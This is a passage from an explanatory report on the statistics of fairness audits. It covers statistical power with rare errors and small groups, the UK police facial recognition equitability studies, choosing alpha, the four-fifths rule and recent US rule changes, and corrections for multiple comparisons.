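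The exaggeration carries over to later audits if they choose their sample size based on a significant gap. Suppose the true FNRs are 5% and 8%, and a small audit reports a gap of 7.5 points, the average for a significant result. A second auditor who plans for rates of 5% and 12.5% will collect about 219 positive cases per group, expecting 80% power. The real power will be about 25%, so the second audit will probably fail to confirm the gap. Achieving 80% power would have required about 1,056 positive cases per group.

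## Small groups and rare errors

Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that police on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces with live facial recognition and had one false match. Even a sample this large cannot show whether the system makes more mistakes with one group than with another, because a single false match must fall in some group even if the error rates are equal. The evidence in a sample depends mostly on its number of errors, and when errors are rare there may be too few for a test to reject equality at all.

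### The fewest errors that can be significant

Suppose an auditor tests the same number of cases from two groups, and the true error rates are low and equal. Each error is then as likely to fall in one group as in the other, like a coin toss. The chance that five errors all fall in the same group is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

If two groups of equal size have at least 25 cases each and only five errors between them, Fisher's exact test cannot reject equal error rates at a two-sided alpha of 0.05. Even the most uneven split, 5–0, gives a p-value above 0.05.

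With six errors, a 6–0 split gives a p-value of 0.031. With eight, only an 8–0 split is significant, because 7–1 gives 0.070. For each total number of errors, the table shows the least uneven significant split, the false-alarm rate, and the power if one group's true error rate is three times the other's.

| Total errors | Least uneven split that rejects | False-alarm rate | Power for a threefold difference |
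|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 6–0 | 3.1% | 18% |
| 8 | 8–0 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 9 | 8–1 | 3.9% | 30% |
| 12 | 10–2 | 3.9% | 39% |
| 20 | 15–5 | 4.1% | 62% |
| 30 | 21–9 | 4.3% | 80% |

If one group's error rate is three times the other's, each error has a 75% chance of falling in that group, so the chance that all eight do is 0.75⁸, or 10%. Power is lower with eight errors than with six because in both cases significance requires all the errors to fall in one group, which is less likely with more errors.

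Other tests reject at slightly different splits. The mid-P version rejects for a 5–0 split (p = 0.031) and a 7–1 split (p = 0.039). With eight errors, this raises the power to 37% but also raises the false-alarm rate to 7%. Pearson's test rejects even for a 4–0 split (p = 0.046), although equal error rates produce such a split, in either direction, 12.5% of the time. The expected count is then 2 errors per group, well below the usual minimum of 5.

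An auditor can check for this problem before collecting data. Suppose the true FNRs are 1% and 3%, and the sample will have 100 positive cases per group. The expected total is four errors. About 79% of samples will contain five or fewer, which is too few for Fisher's test to reject equal error rates. Overall, the test will detect the threefold difference less than 4% of the time. To expect 30 errors, the auditor would need 750 positive cases per group, or 7,500 if the rates were 0.1% and 0.3%.

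If the groups differ in size, the number of errors needed for a significant difference depends on which group has them. With 200 cases in group A and 100 in group B, as in the example audit, four errors are enough if all are in group B (p = 0.024, doubling one tail), but nine are needed if all are in group A (p = 0.049). If group B supplied only 10% of the cases, two errors, both in group B, could be enough (p about 0.02). That result would be fragile, because one further error in group A would raise the p-value to 0.056. Showing that such a small group has a lower error rate than the large one would take at least 36 errors, all in the large group.

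### A Bayesian test for small groups

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* mainly covers selection rates, and calculates similar limits for them at an alpha of 0.05. Its test compares the share of a group that gets a favourable decision with the share among everyone else.

| Unfavourable decisions in the population | Unfavourable decisions needed in the group to reject |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6 out of 10 |
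| 40% | 8 out of 10 |
| 50% | 9 out of 10 |
| 90% | 35 out of 35 |

In the last row, the test would not reject even if a group of 34 people received no favourable decisions. If 90% of decisions are unfavourable overall, the chance of 35 unfavourable decisions in a row is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is half of alpha. The same arithmetic applies to error rates. If a classifier has an FNR of 10%, a group needs at least 35 positive cases, even if the classifier misses none of them, before the test can show that the group fares better than average.

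The paper uses two tests, depending on four counts: the favourable and unfavourable decisions in the group and among everyone else. If all four are at least 30, it uses a Wald test. If any is below 30, it uses a Bayesian test, which treats the unknown rates as having probability distributions:

1. Start with a prior distribution, which describes what rates are plausible before seeing the data. The default is flat, so that every rate from 0 to 100% is equally plausible in each group.
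2. Combine the prior with the observed counts to get a posterior distribution for each group's rate.
3. Draw many pairs of rates from the posterior distributions and calculate the gap for each pair.
4. Take the middle 95% of these gaps, called a credible interval, and reject equality if it excludes zero.

The paper extends both tests to error rates and other measures based on counts of correct and incorrect classifications, but tries this only for the true positive rate and leaves the others for later work. For error rates, the rule would nearly always select the Bayesian test, because a group with an FNR of 5% needs about 600 positive cases to produce 30 misses. In the example audit, the smallest count is the 10 errors in group A. The credible interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 to 15 percentage points, so the Bayesian test rejects equality, whereas the Wald test does not.

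A flat prior is a questionable choice when errors are rare, because it treats an FNR of 90% as just as plausible as one of 5%. Suppose the true FNR is 5% in both a small group and a very large comparison group. If the small group has 20 positive cases, the Bayesian test rejects when there are at least three misses, which happens 7.5% of the time. If it has only four positive cases, the test rejects when there is at least one miss, which happens 18.5% of the time. According to the paper, even a flat prior is a modelling choice, and users can supply another. A prior that favours low rates would be more sensible for rare errors, but the auditor should choose it before seeing the results.

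### Where a fixed threshold disagrees with the test

Many audits skip significance testing and flag any gap larger than some threshold, such as 10 percentage points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* compares this rule with its own tests on two public data sets, COMPAS (defendants) and Adult (US census records). In each of 20 runs, the paper divided each data set at random into two parts for training and one for testing, trained a classifier, and measured the gap in selection rates for groups defined by race, age, sex and their combinations.

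The 0.1 threshold and the test disagreed in both directions. In one small COMPAS group, the gap was larger than 0.1, but the interval was so wide that it included zero. In another, the threshold flagged the group in about half of the splits, while the test never rejected equality. In a large group in the Adult data, the gap was smaller than 0.1, but the test rejected equality. For another Adult group, both methods' results changed from one split to the next.

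If selection rates are near 50% and the comparison group is very large, the two methods are about equally strict for a group of 96 people, where a gap of 10 points is just significant. In smaller groups, it is easier to exceed the threshold than to reach significance, while in larger groups the test also rejects for gaps below the threshold.

These comparisons do not show which method was right, because nobody knows the true gaps. A test may consistently fail to reject for a small group simply because it has almost no power. The 20 splits also reuse the same people, so they are much less informative than 20 separate audits. Unlike a test of exact equality, a threshold can take into account that a significant gap may be too small to matter. A later section covers significance tests that include a threshold.

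### Intervals when there are few errors

Small groups are common in education research. *Beyond “Biased or Not”* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2026) cites a study in which 18 of the 72 students were Hispanic or Latinx. The model's AUC was 0.81 for these students and 0.80 for white students. If each of the 18 had supplied one case and half of the cases were positive, the standard error of their AUC would have been about 0.1, ten times the difference between the two groups.

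Choi and colleagues simulated a classifier that made errors at the same rate in two groups. When a group was small, the estimated bias could be much too large or much too small. Underestimates get less attention, but an auditor who happens to draw unusually easy cases from a minority group could conclude that the classifier is biased against the majority. Correcting that nonexistent bias could then harm the minority.

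Choi and colleagues recommend reporting confidence intervals instead of p-values because non-significant results are easy to misread. But intervals are still limited by the information in the sample, and Wald and bootstrap intervals have zero width when the sample contains no errors. Choi and colleagues use two kinds of interval, including the bootstrap, on data about students dropping out of a course.

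The other kind, Newcombe's hybrid score interval, avoids this. It starts with a Wilson interval for each group's error rate. In the example audit, these intervals run from 2.7% to 9.0% for group A and from 7.0% to 19.8% for group B. It then combines the distances from each observed rate to the end of its interval:

Lower limit = gap − √[(p_B − lower_B)² + (upper_A − p_A)²] = 7 − √(5.0² + 4.0²) ≈ 0.6 points

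The upper limit uses the opposite ends and comes to about 15.1 points. This is very close to the Bayesian interval. For two groups of 50 cases each, with no errors in either, Newcombe's interval runs from about −7 to 7 points, which describes what such an audit has established much better.

### The 2023 police study

British police forces have decided whether face recognition treats ethnic groups equally using tests in which the system made very few errors. Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and raises an alert when a similarity score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people on the watchlist.

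*Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) evaluated NEC software for London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. Mansfield works at the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. The 405 participants, mostly hired extras with some police cadets, walked past police cameras about 4,000 times in total. To get more errors to analyse, the laboratory compared the video with about 178,000 custody photographs, roughly 20 times as many as on any watchlist the police had used.

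None of the 405 were supposed to be in those photographs, so any match was a false positive. The table shows how many people had at least one. It leaves out about two dozen people of mixed or other ethnicity, who had none.

| Threshold | False positives | People with any | Asian (of 98) | Black (of 111) | White (of 170) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
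| 0.60 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | about 19 | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | about 46 | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

At an alpha of 0.05, Mansfield found no significant difference between demographic groups at thresholds of 0.60 and above. At 0.58 and 0.56, the difference between ethnic groups was significant, with a p-value below 0.01 at 0.56. The study recommended a threshold of at least 0.60 where possible.

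With seven people, the study could detect only very large differences. At the 0.60 threshold, Fisher's test, doubling one tail, would find a significant difference between Black people and everyone else only if at least five of the seven were Black. If Black people were three times as likely as others to have a false positive, this would happen about 32% of the time. For 80% power, they would have to be about eight times as likely. At 0.62, with one person, no test could have found a difference.

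The seven people are still more informative than the study suggests. None were white, although white people made up 45% of the people in the three ethnic groups. Fisher's test extended to three groups, which adds up the probabilities of all splits no more likely than the observed 4–3–0, gives a p-value of 0.017. All seven were also between 21 and 30 years old. If age made no difference, the chance that all seven would fall into just one of the four age groups, whichever it was, would be about 1 in 4,000.

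Mansfield does not name the test that gave the non-significant result for false positives. NPL's later reports average each person's error rate within a group and compare the averages. One person with many false positives can make a group's average very uncertain, which might explain why Mansfield's result differs from that of the exact test above. The exact test avoids this problem by counting each person once, but it ignores how often each person was falsely matched. It is also only one of several comparisons by ethnicity, age and sex, which calls for a stricter alpha, as the next section explains.

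The study also measured how often the system recognised people on the watchlist, and compared groups using Welch's t-test, which tests the difference between two averages without assuming that the groups have equal variance. At the 0.60 threshold, the system recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time, with a p-value of 0.051. The published standard deviations give a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points for this gap, so the smallest gap the test could detect with 80% power was about 10 points. The observed gap of 7 points was not significant at the 5% level, but this is weak evidence that the true gap is small.

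### The dispute over the result

Under Mansfield's criteria, a system counts as equitable if the difference between groups is not statistically significant, so a system can pass more easily when fewer people are tested. If the laboratory had tested 40 people instead of 405, almost any system would have met the criterion.

The police summary of the study, *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, is fairly careful about live recognition. It states that the differences between groups are not significant at some settings. It also reports no variation when police search for still photographs in a database, which is accurate for this sample because the software ranked the right person first in every search.

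The Metropolitan Police cited the study to support its claim that its use of live facial recognition was free of bias, according to The Guardian's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition*. Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, replied that the sample was too small to support this claim. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reports that he called seven false matches a weak basis for such general claims about a system that had analysed millions of faces.

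Fussey is right about the inference, but seven is the number of people who had false positives, not the number of false positives, which was 12. Fussey also objected that the study had not assessed false matches at 0.64, the threshold the police use. The study did cover that threshold but found no false matches, so it could not compare the groups there.

We can calculate how high the false positive rate for Black people could be at the 0.64 setting. If a sample of n independent cases contains no errors, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval for the error rate is about 3/n. Black people made about 1,160 of the walks, so the limit is 0.26% if every walk is independent. If each person either always or never triggers a false match, the sample size is effectively the 111 people, and the limit is 2.7%. The appropriate limit is probably between the two. With a watchlist of 10,000 instead of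 178,000, these limits fall to about 1 in 6,900 and 1 in 660. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that false alerts are rare at this setting than that they are equally rare for everyone.

Biometric Update quotes a police statement that facial recognition technology is reliable and that only 1 in more than 33,000 potential matches in 2024 was inaccurate. This is an overall rate, so it does not show whether error rates differ between groups. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports a more direct defence, which Mansfield gave to members of parliament in 2023. Mansfield said that the system shows a bias against Black people at low thresholds, but that the police were not, to Mansfield's knowledge, using those thresholds. If errors are rare enough, even a large relative difference in error rates between groups affects few people.

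Other critics were less concerned with the statistics. National Technology News' *Police live facial recognition* reports that the Minderoo Centre, a research group, welcomed the testing but was troubled that it came after many deployments. The centre also raised ethical and legal concerns that an accuracy test cannot settle.

Results from actual deployments could help, but they also involve small numbers. In Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025), the group's legal and policy officer objects that 80% of the people wrongly flagged in London were Black. An exact 80% requires at least five people. If five people were wrongly flagged, at least four would be Black by chance only 1.6% of the time when a quarter of the people scanned were Black, but 19% of the time when half were. Judging the percentage therefore requires knowing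 both the number of false alerts and the ethnic mix of the people scanned.

### Three later evaluations

The National Physical Laboratory has since tested three more systems, using recordings and photographs of 401 people from the 2023 study, and reported on each. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the Cognitec software that police use to search the Police National Database. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) covers a system for a new Home Office matching service. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) returns to live recognition.

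All three reports use an alpha of 0.05. For two groups they use Welch's t-test, and for three or more they use analysis of variance, which compares several averages at once. The table gives the results for false positives by ethnicity. Thresholds are not comparable between systems.

| System | Threshold | Cases | False positives | Difference between ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec | 0.85 | 3,914 searches | about 8 | Too small to be significant |
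| Cognitec | 0.80 | 3,914 searches | about 105 | Significant (p < 0.001) |
| Idemia | 3,500 | 3,914 searches | 0 | None |
| Idemia | 2,010 | 3,914 searches | about 195 | Not significant (p = 0.088) |
| Corsight | 55 | 3,988 walks | 7, from 3 people | Not significant (p = 0.24) |
| Corsight | 40 | 3,988 walks | about 117 | Significant (p < 0.001) |

At the 0.80 threshold, Cognitec's false positive rates were 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.85, the rates for the three ethnic groups were in the same order, at 0.0%, 0.2% and 0.6%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant because so few errors remained. Raising the threshold reduces the harm because almost nobody is falsely matched, but the loss of significance is not evidence that the software's false positive rates have become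 equal across groups.

The Idemia system made no errors of either kind at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981. However, the laboratory found that range using the same searches on which it reported perfect accuracy, so new photographs could well produce some errors. Even with no errors among 111 Black people, up to about 2.7% of Black people could be prone to false matches.

At the lower Idemia threshold, the test had limited power despite many errors, because the errors came from few people. The false positive rate was 6.6% for Black people and 3.5% for white people, a gap of 3.1 points. Based on the published standard errors, a direct comparison of these two groups had at least 80% power only for gaps of about 4.7 points or more.

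The Corsight result at a threshold of 55 comes from three people: an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. Judging by the group averages, the woman accounted for five of the seven false alerts. With three people, the exact test for three ethnic groups could reject the hypothesis of equal false alert rates only if all three were Asian or all three were Black. The test would have about 18% power if Black people were three times as likely as others to have a false alert, and only about 50% even if they were ten times as likely.

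The National Physical Laboratory nevertheless considers the Corsight system equitable at this threshold, because the differences are not significant. At a threshold of 50, with 21 false alerts from 10 people, the variation by sex and ethnicity was significant, and the laboratory's verdict depends on the size of the watchlist. With 18,000 faces, the expected false positive rate for Black women is 0.27%, above the 0.1% limit that police guidance suggests, so the laboratory considers the system inequitable. With 1,800 faces, the expected rate is 0.027% and the system passes. Setting a limit in advance is better than relying on significance alone, but the standard error of the 0.27% estimate is 0.17 percentage points, so the true rate could be above or below the limit.

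Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that Essex Police suspended live facial recognition after a separate study by academics found that it was significantly more likely to identify Black people than people from other ethnic groups.

The four NPL evaluations use nearly the same few hundred people, so their results are not independent. If the sample happened to include several Black women whose faces resemble many others in the custody photographs, that could affect every system's results. A more reliable comparison between ethnic groups requires more people, because testing more systems on the same people would not fix this problem.

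## Choosing the significance level and dividing it among many tests

The police evaluations used an alpha of 0.05 for every comparison by ethnicity, age and sex. There is no mathematical reason to prefer 0.05 to 0.10 or 0.01. The choice depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss, and on how many tests the auditor runs, since each test adds another chance of a false alarm.

### What changes with alpha

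Suppose an auditor tests 100 classifiers, each on 200 truly positive cases from group A and 100 from group B, as in the example audit. Twenty of the classifiers are biased, with true FNRs of 5% and 12%, and the other 80 have no true gap. The table shows the expected results of Pearson's test.

| Alpha | Gap needed to reject | Power | False alarms | Correct detections | Misses | Share of alarms that are false |
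|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.3 points | 69% | 8 | 13.7 | 6.3 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 6.3 points | 58% | 4 | 11.6 | 8.4 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 8.2 points | 37% | 0.8 | 7.3 | 12.7 | 10% |

Lowering alpha from 0.10 to 0.01 removes nearly all the false alarms, but the test then misses 63% of the biased classifiers.

At an alpha of 0.05, larger samples would only slightly reduce the share of alarms that are false (the last column). With about 245 positive cases per group, the power would be 80%, and 4 of the 20 alarms would be false. As the first section showed, this share depends much more on how common bias is. With the original samples, it would be 62% if 5 of the 100 classifiers were biased and 8% if 50 were.

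### Costs or a convention

One way to choose alpha is to compare the harm of a false alarm with the harm of a miss. In the table, raising alpha from 0.05 to 0.10 adds 4 false alarms and avoids about 2.1 misses, so it is worthwhile if a miss is at least 1.9 times as harmful as a false alarm. Lowering alpha to 0.01 avoids 3.2 false alarms and adds 4.3 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a false alarm is at least 1.3 times as harmful as a miss. If a miss were five times as harmful as a false alarm, the best alpha would be about 0.18, well outside the customary range.

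The best alpha also depends on the sample size. With ten times as many cases, the test would detect more than 99.9% of the biased classifiers even at an alpha of 0.01. Using 0.05 instead would produce five times as many false alarms and detect almost no additional biased classifiers.

Weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from misses is difficult because someone has to estimate both. A false alarm mostly hurts the developer, who may have to withdraw or rebuild a sound classifier, while a miss hurts the people whom the classifier fails. The developer and those people would choose very different values of alpha, and an auditor free to set alpha could choose the value that gives the desired verdict. Fixing alpha at 0.05 by convention prevents this and makes audits comparable, even if 0.05 is seldom the best value for a particular audit.

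*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* presents significance tests as a way to avoid arbitrary thresholds, but users still have to choose alpha. As a sensible compromise, a regulator or standards body could set one alpha for each type of audit after weighing the consequences of a wrong test result, and auditors could report the p-value so that readers can apply a different standard.

### Two or three standard deviations

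US courts have used such conventions for about fifty years. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the Supreme Court considered a Texas county where 79% of residents were Mexican American, but only 39% of people summoned for grand juries were. The Court remarked that in large samples, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" from the expected number would make a social scientist doubt that the selection was random. The difference in that case was about 29 standard deviations.

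*Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977) applied the same test to hiring. A Missouri school district had hired 405 teachers in two years, 15 of them Black. Compared with all teachers in the St. Louis area, of whom 15.4% were Black, that was about 6.5 standard deviations below the expected number. Excluding the city itself lowered the Black share to 5.7% and the shortfall to 1.7 standard deviations. The choice of comparison population therefore mattered more than whether the threshold was two or three standard deviations.

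The number of standard deviations is the z statistic, so a threshold of two corresponds to an alpha of 0.046 and a threshold of three to 0.0027, a 17-fold difference. The example audit has a z of 2.19, which meets the threshold of two but not three. If its observed rates were the true ones, the test would have 57% power at two standard deviations and 24% at three.

### The four-fifths rule

Another convention is based on the size of the disparity. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat a selection rate below four-fifths of another group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. As Raghavan and Kim explain, this was a rule of thumb to help the agencies decide which employers to investigate. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count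 if the numbers are small.

The table compares the rule with the pooled z-test. Raghavan and Kim supply the rates in the first four rows and the numbers of applicants in the first two.

| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Ratio | Standard deviations | Below four-fifths? | Significant at 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 30% and 20% | 0.67 | 1.6 | Yes | No |
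| 1,000 | 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| 100 | 90% and 73% | 0.81 | 3.1 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | 50% and 48% | 0.96 | 4.0 | No | Yes |

In the first row, hiring one more woman and one fewer man would result in adverse impact against men instead of women under the four-fifths rule. If an employer had ten applicants from each group and a true selection rate of 25% for both, one group's observed selection rate would be less than four-fifths of the other's about 78% of the time. With 100 applicants from each group, this would still happen about 36% of the time. Raghavan and Kim rightly consider the disparity in the second row more meaningful than the one in the first, but the second disparity is not statistically significant even at an alpha of 0.10.

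The last row shows the opposite problem, which is that with enough applicants, a test will detect differences too small to justify legal action. Raghavan and Kim report that courts therefore consider both the size of a disparity and its significance, without a fixed formula. Courts can find disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a group, even when the ratio is above four-fifths, and can decline to find it when the ratio is lower. Even if the statistical disparity is convincing, the employer can still try to justify the practice.

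Raghavan and Kim's other criticism is of developers who treat the rule as a goal. Some run a set of tests, remove the data attributes that contribute to a significant difference, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. The developer may then meet the standard without understanding or correcting the cause of the disparity. Testing error rates takes into account whether the selections were correct, which comparing selection rates does not, but developers can still rebuild a model until it passes.

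The ratio is especially misleading for a classifier with few errors. In the example, the true positive rates are 95% and 88%, a ratio of 0.93, which passes easily. But the FNRs are 5% and 12%, so the classifier misses people in group B 2.4 times as often. The rule would allow group B's true positive rate to fall to 76%, an FNR of 24%, which is almost five times group A's. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* describes the rule as a threshold of 0.2 for the difference between two rates, which is a different criterion from a ratio of 0.8.

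### US federal rules in late 2026

The federal government is abandoning the Guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of June 9, concludes that they are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of an employer's likely intent. It still accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination.

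According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*, the government's personnel office has since deleted references to the Guidelines from its own rules, effective July 31, with limited effect on private employers. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, in force since October 26, withdrew the main anti-discrimination rules for federal contractors, including, according to HR Daily Advisor, the department's version of the Guidelines. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has also stopped bringing cases based on disparate impact.

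The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, is preparing to rescind the Guidelines too. National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The commission does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

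The statute has not changed. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the disparate-impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act still protect workers from unfair AI hiring tools. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and courts base their use of significance tests on their own decisions, not on the Guidelines.

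Acting on a disparity can also carry legal risks. The Office of Legal Counsel recounts that New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable.

A rule can require both significance and a minimum gap, as did a draft testing rule for life insurers that Colorado's insurance regulator published in 2023. The draft called for further investigation if a racial group's approval rate differed from that of white applicants by at least 5 percentage points and the p-value was below 0.05. Under such a rule, the 2-point difference in the last row of the table above would not lead to further investigation. Meeting both conditions does not establish that the true gap is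 at least 5 points. Testing that requires a different null hypothesis, which a later section covers.

### Many groups and many measures

An auditor who runs 20 independent tests at an alpha of 0.05, all with true null hypotheses, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Five ethnic groups form ten pairs, so comparing both the FNR and the FPR for each pair takes 20 tests. These tests are not independent, because each group appears in four pairs. If the groups are of equal size, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 49%, which is lower than the 64% for 20 independent tests but still far above 5%.

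Including intersectional groups, such as women over 65, makes the number of tests grow much faster. With five yes-or-no attributes, a group's definition can require a "yes", require a "no" or ignore each attribute, which gives 242 groups besides the whole population. Ten attributes give 59,048. *Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (2024) explains that finding the worst-treated group can itself be computationally hard, equivalent to a learning problem that researchers believed to be intractable in general.

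Running many tests can also help a developer who wants a classifier to pass. Suppose a test has 58% power and the developer rebuilds the classifier without reducing the true gap. If each version is tested on a fresh sample, there is an 80% chance that at least one of three versions will pass. Testing one classifier every month also multiplies the number of tests, as the next section discusses.

### Three corrections on one list

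Suppose an auditor compares the FNR in each of eight groups with the FNR among everyone else and gets the p-values below. The fifth p-value comes from the example audit. The last three columns each give the cutoffs for one method at a level of 0.05, with rejected hypotheses in bold.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | **0.0063** | **0.0063** | **0.0063** |
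| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | **0.0071** | **0.0125** |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | **0.0188** |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | **0.0250** |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | **0.0313** |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.340 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.720 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, the auditor would reject six of the eight null hypotheses.

The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625, and the correction rejects one of the eight null hypotheses. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the probability of any false alarm, called the family-wise error rate, is at most 8 × 0.00625 = 0.05. This bound holds however the tests depend on each other.

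Holm's method gives the same guarantee but rejects at least as many hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with alpha divided by 8, the next with alpha divided by 7, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. Here it rejects two. The cutoffs can rise because, if five of the eight null hypotheses are true, all five are still untested when the method reaches the first of them, so the cutoff there is at most alpha divided by 5, which is strict enough for five true hypotheses. Since Holm's method needs no further assumptions, the only statistical reason to prefer Bonferroni's is that its single cutoff makes it easier to plan a sample size.

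The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a cutoff equal to its rank times alpha, divided by the number of tests. It then finds the largest p-value at or below its cutoff and rejects that hypothesis and every hypothesis with a smaller p-value. The fifth p-value, 0.028, is the last to meet its cutoff, 0.0313, so the method rejects the first five hypotheses. These include the fourth, although its p-value of 0.027 is above its cutoff of 0.025. The usual guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence.

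For the 100 classifiers from the beginning, Bonferroni's cutoff would be 0.0005, and the test would detect only about 2.5 of the 20 biased classifiers on average. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the cutoff would be around 0.0024, and the test would detect about 4.5. Without a correction, the auditor would detect 11.6 on average but also raise 4 false alarms.

An auditor can make up for the lost power with more data. For 80% power, a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests raises the required number of cases per group by about 90%, from 245 to 466 in the example. A correction for 48 tests slightly more than doubles the number. The required number grows slowly as tests are added, but an auditor who applies the correction without enlarging the sample will miss many real gaps.

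### One test for several groups

An auditor can begin with one chi-squared test of whether all the groups have the same error rate, instead of testing each pair. The table has a row for each group and columns for errors and correct classifications, and the statistic is the same sum as for two groups. The critical value at 0.05 rises with the number of groups, from 3.84 for two to 7.81 for four and 16.9 for ten. A single group with a high error rate is therefore harder to detect among many groups with equal rates, but several moderate differences can add up to a significant result.

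Gursoy and Kakadiaris apply their broader test, which includes all four classification outcomes, to COMPAS predictions of violent reoffending for 4,020 defendants. It rejected equality by sex, by race and by the combination of the two, with p-values below 0.001. They also report the size of the association with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 to 1:

V = √[χ² / (n × m)]

Here n is the number of cases, and m is one less than the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Dividing by n keeps V from growing just because the sample does. V was 0.12 for sex, 0.13 for race and 0.16 for the combination, which Gursoy and Kakadiaris call small. The label "small" is not very informative, because the FPR was 31% for African-American defendants and 15% for white ones.

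A significant result for the whole table does not show which groups differ. To find out, Gursoy and Kakadiaris compare each cell's count with its expected value, using either a Bonferroni correction for the number of cells or an alpha of 0.001, which corresponds to 3.29 standard deviations. For women, there were 50 false negatives, 2.0 standard deviations below the expected 64. This could suggest that the classifier was slightly less likely to miss women who reoffended.

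Only 77 women reoffended by committing a violent offence, so the cell count was low. The classifier missed 50 of them, a false negative rate of 65%. It missed 256 of the 575 men who reoffended violently, or 45%. Pearson's chi-squared test on these counts gives a p-value of 0.0007.

For the FNR, it is better to test only the truly positive cases and then compare pairs of groups. The published counts allow this for the four largest racial categories.

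| Group | Truly positive cases | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| African-American | 404 | 38% |
| Caucasian | 174 | 63% |
| Hispanic | 35 | 71% |
| Other | 35 | 49% |

The chi-squared statistic is about 39.6, far above the 7.81 needed to reject equality. Two of the six pairwise comparisons are significant after Holm's correction, and they show that African-American defendants had a lower FNR than both Caucasian and Hispanic defendants. The gap between the Hispanic and "Other" groups is 23 percentage points, almost as large as the one between African-American and Caucasian defendants. But each of these two groups has only 35 cases, so the p-value for their comparison is 0.051 even without a correction.

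### Guarantees for overlapping groups

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, set different error standards for certifying and flagging groups. An auditor certifies a group if the data show that the classifier performs well enough for it, and flags a group if they show a disparity larger than some tolerance. The method keeps the probability of any false certificate to at most alpha in large samples, but it limits only the false discovery rate for flags, because Cherian and Candès consider a false flag less serious than a false certificate.

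One kind of certificate bounds each group's disparity. The margin of error is based on the largest change in any group's estimated disparity in each bootstrap resample, as in the face-recognition method of Schuckers and colleagues. The resamples preserve the overlap between groups such as women and women under 25, so this method loses less power than the Bonferroni correction, which ignores that overlap.

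Schuckers and colleagues used one margin for every group, but Cherian and Candès scale the movements by group size, so larger groups get narrower margins. In one simulation with 400 cases, the method could certify 43% of the adequate groups with this scaling, compared with 15% without it.

The guarantee is less reliable in small samples. Cherian and Candès ran simulations in which all the bounds should have been correct at once 90% of the time. They were all correct in only 81% to 87% of simulations with 100 to 400 cases, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600 cases. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) warns that extremely small groups have their own statistical problems.

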